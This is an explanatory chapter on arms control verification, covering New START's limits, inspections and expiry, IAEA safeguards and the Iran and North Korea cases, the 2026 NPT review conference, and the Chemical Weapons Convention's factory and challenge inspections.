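Neither side was ready to give up its longest-range weapons, so for those they negotiated ceilings. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991 and later a model for some proposed AI treaties, expired in December 2009. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed its successor, New START, in Prague on 8 April 2010. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 and gave both sides seven years to come within three limits, set out in Article II of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010):

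- 700 deployed delivery vehicles, meaning land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers equipped for nuclear weapons;
- 1,550 warheads on those delivery vehicles;
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not.

A missile counts as deployed when it is in an operational launcher. The third limit was a late addition. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, written for the Senate, explains that this limit was meant to stop a party from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers and quickly loading them to exceed the treaty's limits. Each side chose its own mix of forces within the limits.

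START had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, however many a particular missile carried. New START instead counted the reentry vehicles (the parts that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) actually on each missile. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so an actual count for them would have been zero, although the weapons are often stored nearby. The negotiators therefore agreed to count one warhead per deployed bomber. The US analysis justifies this lenient figure on the ground that bombers are too slow for a surprise first strike.

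Suppose a country has 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each, 220 submarine missiles with five each, 60 deployed bombers, and 115 empty launchers and bombers under repair.

| | Toward 700 | Toward 1,550 | Toward 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 land-based missiles | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 220 submarine missiles | 220 | 1,100 | 220 |
| 60 deployed bombers | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 115 empty launchers and bombers under repair | 0 | 0 | 115 |
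| Total | 680 | 1,560 | 795 |

The country is ten warheads over the limit. It can comply by taking one warhead off each of ten submarine missiles, without dismantling any launchers. If each bomber can carry 16 weapons, the country could still deliver 2,450 warheads, 900 more than the limit, because New START counts each bomber as one warhead. If START had assigned eight warheads to each submarine missile, the 220 missiles would have counted as 1,760 warheads under that treaty instead of 1,100.

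Counting actual warheads is more accurate, but it requires inspectors to look under the nose cone, because satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. It also allows what specialists call uploading. New START did not limit warheads in storage, so a party could put them back on its missiles without building anything new.

### Declarations, notifications and serial numbers

Each side gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers, bombers and bases, and updated it every six months. Between updates they sent notifications through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange official messages. For example, if a crew took a missile out of its launcher for maintenance, its government had five days to report it. A government had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory, so that the other side could watch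 for it by satellite. Under Article X, neither side could interfere with the other's satellites or use concealment to evade them, although ordinary cover at missile bases was allowed.

Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, similar to a serial number. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the owner applied the identifier with its own technology, told the other side what it was and could never change it. An inspector who read a number at a base could compare it with the database and with the missile's reported movements. A secretly built missile would have had no legitimate number, so its owner would have had to keep it away from every place an inspector might visit.

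Critics thought New START's verification system was too limited. The Heritage Foundation's *New START: Potemkin Village Verification* argued that only two of START's main verification provisions had survived relatively intact. Continuous monitoring at Votkinsk had ended when START expired, so Americans no longer watched new missiles leave the factory. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* emphasized what the treaty added, especially the identifiers and the first checks of actual warhead numbers. The critics' concern about undeclared production was reasonable, especially for mobile missiles, which are harder to find than silos. But START's inspectors could only confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than the number assigned to its type, which would not have been enough to enforce New START's warhead limit.

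### One inspection, step by step

Under New START, each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could be Type One inspections, at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and up to eight could be Type Two inspections, at places such as storage depots, repair plants and sites where crews had dismantled weapons.

The United States announced an inspection team's arrival at least 32 hours in advance but did not name the base. Up to ten inspectors, at least two of them Russian speakers, landed at one of two agreed airports in civilian clothes. Russian escorts checked their equipment to make sure it could not be used for spying. Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base in writing. Russia then had one hour to stop anything large enough to hold a missile from leaving the base and to halt all work on the warheads there. If fewer than half of the base's deployed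 missiles were present, perhaps because mobile launchers were out on patrol, the team could choose another site or go home without using up one of its inspections.

Russia had 24 hours to get the team to the base. There the escorts gave a briefing of no more than an hour, in which they declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The Americans picked one missile. Russian crews opened it or moved its front section to a place where the inspectors could count the reentry vehicles, which the Russians could hide under individual covers to protect the design. If the escorts said an object on the missile was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. The inspectors also read the missile's identifier. They could not take photographs themselves but could ask the Russians to photograph anything that remained unclear. Both sides then signed a report, and the team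 either went on to another site or left the country within a day of returning to the airport.

Ten such visits a year were enough to make large-scale cheating very risky. Suppose a country with 400 missiles secretly adds two warheads to each of 20 of them. If inspectors pick ten missiles at random over a year, they have about a 40 percent chance of picking at least one of the 20. But the country would gain only 40 warheads, less than 3 percent of the limit. To gain 300, it would have to add warheads to 150 missiles, and the chance of detection would be about 99 percent. This calculation assumes that the country cannot remove the extra warheads from a chosen missile before the inspectors reach it, which is why the freeze came so soon after they named the base. It covers only declared missiles, so finding hidden ones still depended on satellites and other intelligence.

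Either side could take questions raised by inspections or satellite images to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a standing body of officials from both governments. The commission could also agree on technical changes to the inspection rules without a new ratification. It had no judge or independent chair, so a dispute ended only when both governments accepted an answer.

By early 2023 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States 1,420. Military planners on each side knew the size and location of the other's forces in far more detail than satellites alone could have provided, so they did not have to assume the worst.

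### From suspension to expiry

The two governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In early 2021 they agreed to extend New START for five years, the longest extension it allowed. They did so by exchanging notes on 26 January, according to the Russian Embassy in the USA's *President of Russia Vladimir Putin signed the Federal Law* (2021). Russia's parliament ratified the extension, while the US president needed no new Senate vote because senators had already approved the treaty's extension clause.

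Inspections never resumed. After launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia complained that Western sanctions and flight bans kept its inspectors from travelling. In August it withdrew all its facilities from inspection, citing a clause on temporary exemptions. The negotiators had meant that clause for rare cases, such as a base damaged by a natural disaster or in use for an unrelated military operation. In January 2023 the United States formally declared Russia in violation of the treaty.

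Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the following month. He said that earlier arms treaties had been signed in a climate of trust that no longer existed, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). Russia had already objected that the United States no longer counted submarine launchers and bombers it had converted, because Russian inspectors could not confirm that the conversions were irreversible. New START had a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, but no court had jurisdiction to decide the question.

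The United States responded in kind by withholding its data, stopping most notifications and barring Russian inspectors, but Russia did not resume participation. The American response had little effect because Russia had already decided that it could do without American data and wanted to put pressure on the United States over Ukraine. Both governments still said they would keep to the numerical limits, so the threat of a renewed build-up may have continued to restrain them. But confidence in the warhead count declined. In January 2025 the State Department judged that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Inspections at Russian bases would have given it better evidence of whether Russia had done so.

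### Limits without a treaty

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The White House press secretary said the idea sounded "pretty good", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*, but no agreement followed. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without restrictions for the first time in more than half a century (Isachenkov 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*).

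Six days later Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as Washington did. This is only a unilateral political commitment. The Moscow Times' *Lavrov Says Russia Will Stick to Nuclear Weapons Limits if U.S. Does* (2026) reported that Washington had not responded to Putin's offer, but the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says that Donald Trump turned it down. In November Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization said they regretted that nobody had put the proposal into effect, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

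Experts disagreed about whether the offer was worth accepting. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the US team that negotiated New START, told senators that informal limits could still be useful. She warned that without them the United States might face "a rapid Russian upload campaign" on top of China's build-up, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* reported. Lavikainen (2026), in *Expiration of New START*, thought the offer deserved suspicion. Both had a point. Each side can still roughly check the other's launcher numbers by satellite, and a mutual promise would have had few drawbacks for Washington in the short run. But Putin did not offer to bring inspectors back, and without them neither side can reliably check the warhead limit, the one a party could break fastest.

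The Trump administration's main objection to New START was that it left out China. RTVE, citing figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads in 2026, up from between 100 and 200 in 2006. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) explains that China has resisted a three-way treaty partly because its arsenal is still far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Equal ceilings would either let China build up or require the other two to cut very deeply, and unequal ceilings would commit China to a permanently smaller force.

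Washington and Moscow did not begin talks. In June the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the US had signalled interest but that there was no dialogue, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026). In October Moscow still saw no basis for dialogue, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026).

Trump then surprised many observers by asking to discuss nuclear reductions at a meeting with Putin and Xi Jinping, according to Höller's *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi* (2026), written shortly beforehand. The three leaders met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their joint statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and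 preventing proliferation. The declaration contains no limits on weapons, no exchange of data and no date for talks.

The Arms Control Association calls this useful but far too little. In 2022, the same three countries, with Britain and France, made the same statement about nuclear war and also endorsed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. All five have regularly discussed nuclear issues since 2010 without agreeing on any reductions. The association proposes that they freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START.

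The day after the summit, Ryabkov said the declaration could become a starting point but that he saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well. He added, in Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*, that Russia would not discuss nuclear risks separately from the other factors affecting strategic stability, including new military technologies. As of December 2026, no negotiations on nuclear limits were under way.

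## The Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspections and Iran

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires the United States and Russia to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament, even without a successor to New START. It opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Almost every state has joined, and most members have promised never to have nuclear weapons.

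### An unequal bargain

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify, and every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The bargain has four main terms:

- non-nuclear states may not make or acquire nuclear weapons, and must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna;
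- nuclear-weapon states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear states to make them;
- every party may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those with the technology should share it;
- every party must pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

The promise not to build weapons is precise and inspectors check it, but the promise to negotiate disarmament has no deadline or inspectors. Many non-nuclear states would not accept these terms permanently, so the treaty was to run for 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely without a vote. In return, the nuclear-weapon states agreed to disarmament principles, including a test-ban treaty by 1996, and the conference called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. These were political commitments.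 The test ban is still not in force and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist, but the non-nuclear states can no longer threaten to let the NPT lapse.

India refused to join because the treaty would have allowed China to have nuclear weapons but not India. Pakistan would not join without India. Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, has preferred not to depend on its neighbours' promises. All three would now have to dismantle their arsenals to join. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls.

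### What the inspectors do

Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspections with which the IAEA tries to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either is usually the hardest part of building one, so inspectors track nuclear material. Treaty parties without nuclear weapons must put all their nuclear material under safeguards. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular items, and the five nuclear-weapon states only on facilities they volunteer.

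The state first declares its nuclear material and the design of each facility, and inspectors compare the design with the building. After that, the state reports what material enters and leaves.

Material accounting then works much like a warehouse stock-take. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships out 100 kg. Its books should show 520 kg. If the operator measures 518 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for, perhaps because of an inaccurate scale, residue in the pipes or theft. In a large plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, measurements accurate to 1 percent leave a margin of error of 80 kg, enough for several bombs.

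Because of this uncertainty, the agency also uses seals and cameras. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container since inspectors last measured its contents, and cameras record movements between visits. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If the record is broken, inspectors have to measure everything again and may never be able to reconstruct what happened in the gap.

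IAEA inspectors compare a site's records with what they find, weigh and sample material, and collect surveillance recordings. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, which laboratories test for uranium. The laboratories can identify single particles and measure how enriched they are. Such particles are extremely hard to remove from a building. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

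Until the 1990s, IAEA inspectors concentrated on material that states had declared. Iraq, an NPT member, exploited this by running a secret enrichment programme, partly at the same complex near Baghdad where inspectors regularly checked its declared fuel. Inspectors learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement. States that accept it must also declare their uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and nuclear research, including work that uses no nuclear material, and admit inspectors to more places, often at 24 hours' notice. More than 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol into force. In other states, the agency can check declared material but has little basis for concluding that there is no undeclared material.

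States accept these visits more readily than they would inspectors at missile bases, because a civilian reactor usually contains few military secrets. The trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe is therefore much milder, at least for a state that does not expect an attack.

### How much material, and how fast

To decide how small a diversion its inspectors should be able to detect, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity". Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines this as the approximate amount of material with which a state might be able to make a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. For less enriched uranium, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation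 Studies, points out that these amounts allow for losses in manufacturing and are not critical masses. A skilled designer might need less material.

The timeliness goal sets how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion. It is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials inside spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. The agency bases the goal on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts, assuming it had already built and tested everything else, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. That could take one to three weeks for highly enriched uranium, so even a monthly check could come too late for other governments to respond.

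Iran's stockpile shows how the standard works. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimated the amounts as of 13 June 2025. Most of this uranium was at low enrichment, but 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60 percent. At 60 percent, that contains 440.9 × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235, and 264.5 ÷ 25 = 10.6 significant quantities. The same calculation for the rest of the uranium that Iran held as gas gives:

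| Enriched up to | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 (kg, at most) | Significant quantities (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 440.9 | 264.5 | 10.6 |
| 20% | 184.1 | 36.8 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 | 301.2 | 4.0 |
| 2% | 2,391.1 | 47.8 | 0.6 |

The 60 percent material is the most worrying because it needs little further enrichment to reach 90 percent, the usual level for weapons. In natural uranium, about 139 atoms in every 140 are the wrong isotope for a bomb, and enrichment consists of removing them. At 60 percent, only two atoms in every five are the wrong isotope, so Iran had already done nearly all the enrichment work. It would still have had to finish enriching the material, convert it to metal and build a working device.

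### From the inspectors to the Security Council

IAEA inspectors can report a breach but cannot punish it. Under the agency's statute, they report to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. If the board finds non-compliance, it must report the finding to the UN Security Council and call on the state to correct the breach. The council can order the state to act and can impose sanctions that bind all UN members. Either step requires nine of the council's fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members, the same five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers.

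Enforcement can stop at each of these steps. A state may keep inspectors out. The board may decline to make a finding, as it did in 2004 after South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 percent. The council may also do nothing. In 2011 the board reported Syria to the council for building an undeclared reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007, but Russia and China opposed any action.

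### North Korea's disputed withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, but the inspectors' samples indicated several times. The IAEA demanded to see two sites thought to hold nuclear waste, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. The NPT's withdrawal clause is like the test ban's, but requires three months' notice instead of six. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice ran out, after talks with the United States.

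A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. When the deal collapsed in late 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, saying that only one day remained of its earlier notice of withdrawal. Many governments thought it had to give three months' notice again. The parties have never settled the question, and the chairs of their meetings have put North Korea's nameplate aside to avoid a decision. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

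The procedural dispute mattered less than the withdrawal clause, since proper notice would have delayed the exit by only three months. The clause allows a state to acquire reactors and expertise as a member and then leave to build a bomb. Under general treaty law, the state remains responsible for earlier breaches, but somebody still has to act on them. The Security Council receives the notice and could treat the withdrawal as a threat to peace. In 1993 it only asked North Korea to reconsider, and it imposed no sanctions until 2006, more than three years after the IAEA's board had reported the country to it. Several governments have proposed that a departing state should return the equipment it received or keep it under safeguards, but the NPT's parties, who normally decide by consensus, have not adopted such a rule.

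### Iran and the snapback clause

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Inspectors visited the next year and found that Iran had hidden nuclear work for almost two decades. France, Germany and Britain opened talks, and the IAEA's board waited until September 2005 to find Iran in non-compliance and until February 2006 to report it to the Security Council.

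This time the permanent members cooperated. Between 2006 and 2010 the council adopted six resolutions, which ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and imposed increasingly severe sanctions. Iran kept adding centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but US and European measures against its oil exports and banks greatly increased the economic cost of defying the council.

On 14 July 2015, Iran, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and Germany agreed on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, usually called the Iran nuclear deal. It limited Iran to 300 kg of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 percent for fifteen years, cut the number of working centrifuges and required Iran to apply the Additional Protocol. US officials estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one weapon, up from two or three months. In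 exchange, the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions.

Western governments worried that once the UN sanctions were gone, Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring them back. The negotiators solved this with a clause known as snapback, which the Security Council wrote into Resolution 2231. Any participant could complain of serious non-performance. If the council did not then adopt a resolution within thirty days to continue the sanctions relief, the old sanctions returned automatically. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, and no other member could use a veto to stop their return. The WTO's rule on authorising retaliation works similarly. The clause was due to expire in October 2025.

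The deal itself was a political commitment. On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the United States was leaving it, although the IAEA had been confirming Iran's compliance. The United States reimposed sanctions, and Iran kept to the limits for another year before abandoning them step by step. By February 2021 Iran had stopped implementing the deal altogether, including the Additional Protocol, and in June 2022 it removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment. The agency permanently lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. In 2025 the IAEA estimated that verifying the deal and the Additional Protocol cost €10.4 million a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of the military operations that followed.

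### The strikes and the missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance again, this time for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The same day Iran told the IAEA that it planned a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the agency cancelled the visit. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The attacks ended two days later. They had badly damaged Iran's main enrichment plants, which had held more than 20,000 centrifuges. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

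France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback at the end of August. A resolution to continue the sanctions relief won only four votes, and the old sanctions resolutions took effect again on 28 September, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reported. The snapback clause avoided a veto, as its drafters had planned, but it did not restore inspections. Iran was already under severe US sanctions and had just been bombed, so it had little left to lose from UN measures. Iran said it would stay in the NPT but suspend the arrangement it had signed in Cairo that month for bringing inspectors back. It formally ended the arrangement in November, after the IAEA's board passed another resolution.

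The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi advising on verification. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. By June inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power plant, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium.

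*IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA believes more than 200 kg of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent remains at one site. That would be almost five significant quantities. Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify this.

The board took fifteen months after its finding to report Iran. A joint Western statement, published by the UK government as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), acknowledged that the statute makes reporting mandatory and that the board had repeatedly delayed it to give Iran more time. The board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

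Iran replied that the attacks had caused the situation the board was condemning, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). This objection has some merit for the bombed sites, where Iran says safe access is impossible. But the attacks do not explain why inspectors cannot visit undamaged facilities, or the uranium traces, which the agency had been investigating for years before the war.

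The report had little immediate effect at the Security Council. Russia and China had joined Iran in condemning it, and Davenport and Rostampour (2026), in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, thought council action unlikely. On 17 September the two countries vetoed a US draft to extend the work of the experts who monitor the restored sanctions. Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, reports that the draft had 11 votes in favour. China blamed the impasse on the US exit from the deal and on two rounds of strikes during negotiations, according to UN News' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). Snapback could restore the sanctions on paper without a vote, but extending the experts' work required one. Russia had also used its veto in 2024 to end the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

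On 27 October, Russia and China also voted against the agenda of a council meeting on Iran, but they could not block it because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. The following month the IAEA said it still could not conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency suggested gradual steps towards the inspectors' return. By then it had not checked the highly enriched uranium for more than seventeen months, although it aims to do so every month.

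The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium but left inspectors knowing much less about what Iran still has. The strikes may also make other governments more cautious about inspections, because they might reasonably worry that telling the IAEA where their facilities are could help an enemy bomb them.

### The 2026 review conference

The parties review the NPT roughly every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. They failed for the third time in a row at the conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026. They last succeeded in 2010, as Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) noted.

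The president of the conference, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, never put the draft to a decision because he could see it would fail. He said a very important reason was a sentence stating that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on language faulting Iran, according to diplomats cited in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). Iran rejected that language and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. Negotiators had already removed other contentious passages, including concern about North Korea and a call for talks on a successor to New START, according to *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026).

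Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the deadlock on a single regional issue and thinks review conferences should stop focusing on such disputes. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, attributes it to divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The deleted passages support Khotcholava's view, since the text would still have offered little on disarmament without the sentence on Iran. The failure does not change any state's legal obligations. But non-nuclear states agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely partly in return for stronger reviews, and they have now gone sixteen years without an agreed result.

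### Why only nine states have the bomb

In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. North Korea is the only country that joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state and later tested a weapon.

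Defenders of the treaty argue that it lets neighbours give up the bomb together, each knowing that inspectors are checking the other. It also lets a state that has built nuclear weapons return to non-nuclear status, as South Africa did when it dismantled six weapons, joined in 1991 and opened its records to the IAEA. But the selection problem that Downs and colleagues raise applies here, because states that did not want the bomb were happy to promise not to build it. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) tries to correct for this and still finds that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, though no statistical correction can fully reveal what a government would have done without the treaty.

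The rival explanation is that alliances and force limited the spread of nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build bombs but relied on American protection. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to abandon a weapons programme by putting their alliance at risk, and in 1988 it made Taiwan close a research reactor. Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. The record of force is mixed, however. After the 1981 strike, Iraq put far more people and money into a secret programme. The 1991 war and the years of inspections that followed ended that programme.

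The two explanations are partly compatible. The United States used its alliance with South Korea as leverage to get it to ratify the NPT in 1975, and the treaty added a public promise and inspectors to check it. Alliances explain restraint less well in countries such as Sweden, which had no US guarantee and gave up its nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s while the treaty was being negotiated. Inspections have achieved least against governments that were determined to continue their weapons programmes and had a permanent member of the Security Council willing to protect them.

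## Chemical and biological weapons: one ban with inspectors and one without

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) apply the same ban to every party, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep their nuclear weapons. No party may develop, make or stockpile chemical or biological weapons, and any party that has them must destroy them. Both conventions are legally binding, almost every state has joined both, and no state has left either. They differ mainly in verification. The chemical convention has an organisation in The Hague with its own inspectors, while the BWC has a support unit of a few officials in Geneva and no inspectors.

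### A ban defined by purpose

Many poisons have ordinary uses. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and phosgene, which killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, is a raw material for plastics. A list of forbidden substances would either ban chemicals that industry needs or leave out chemicals that an army could use, so the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention defined chemical weapons by purpose. In the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, Article II covers all toxic chemicals "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", such as industry, medicine, farming and protection against chemical attack. The type and quantity of a chemical must also fit its permitted purpose.

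Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. A waterworks may store tonnes of chlorine, but chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when an air force puts it in a barrel bomb. The ban also covers newly invented poisons without any amendment.

Inspectors cannot visit every site that holds toxic chemicals, so the convention uses three lists, called schedules, to determine what companies must declare and which sites inspectors may routinely visit. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry makes in bulk.

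| Category | Examples | Declaration required above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | 100 g | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Methanol, urea | 200 tonnes (30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine) | 200 tonnes |

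A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks.

The schedules can omit newer agents. In 2018, when no schedule listed Novichok nerve agents, attackers used one against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. The general-purpose criterion already made their use as a weapon illegal, but a laboratory making small amounts did not have to declare them. The parties added them to Schedule 1 in November 2019, the first change to the schedules since the convention took effect.

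### Inspecting factories without taking their secrets

The OPCW carries out about 240 inspections of chemical plants in a normal year. A Schedule 2 plant gets 48 hours' notice and a visit of up to four days, and a Schedule 3 plant gets five days' notice and a visit of one day. The inspectors compare production records with the country's declaration, walk through the plant to see whether its equipment fits the declared product, and may take samples. They also look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals.

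A chemical company might fear that inspectors will pass its recipes to a competitor. The convention deals with this through managed access, which are rules for showing inspectors what they need while hiding the rest. The hosts may cover equipment, log off computers and put away papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. They can also limit sample analysis to checking whether a scheduled chemical is present. The inspectors' instrument then compares the sample with a library of relevant chemicals and reports only matches, so it does not reveal a company's secret catalyst. If the hosts close off a room, they must make every reasonable effort to prove another way that nothing illegal is inside.

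Managed access eases the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. It works best when inspectors need to answer a narrow question, such as whether a plant makes a sarin ingredient. The chemical industry helped design the rules and practised them in trial inspections before the negotiations ended, which reduced its opposition.

### Challenge inspections

Routine visits cover only declared plants. If a party suspects a secret one, it can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote within twelve hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the convention. The accused state receives at least twelve hours' notice before the team arrives. It may then negotiate over how close the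 inspectors can go, but it must let them inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

No party is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force in 1997. The OPCW (2025) noted that review conferences have repeatedly told its staff to stay ready for one. Governments have several reasons to hold back. The accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence and might face a request in return. Four and a half days is also long enough to move equipment, and a team that finds nothing would seem to clear a state that is cheating. The United States weakened the procedure further with a 1998 law that allows its president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

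*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018. Instead, they bombed three Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the sites, a research centre at Barzah, the previous November and had seen no banned activity. A challenge inspection could have shown whether that had changed, but it would not have punished the Douma attack, as the strikes were also meant to do.

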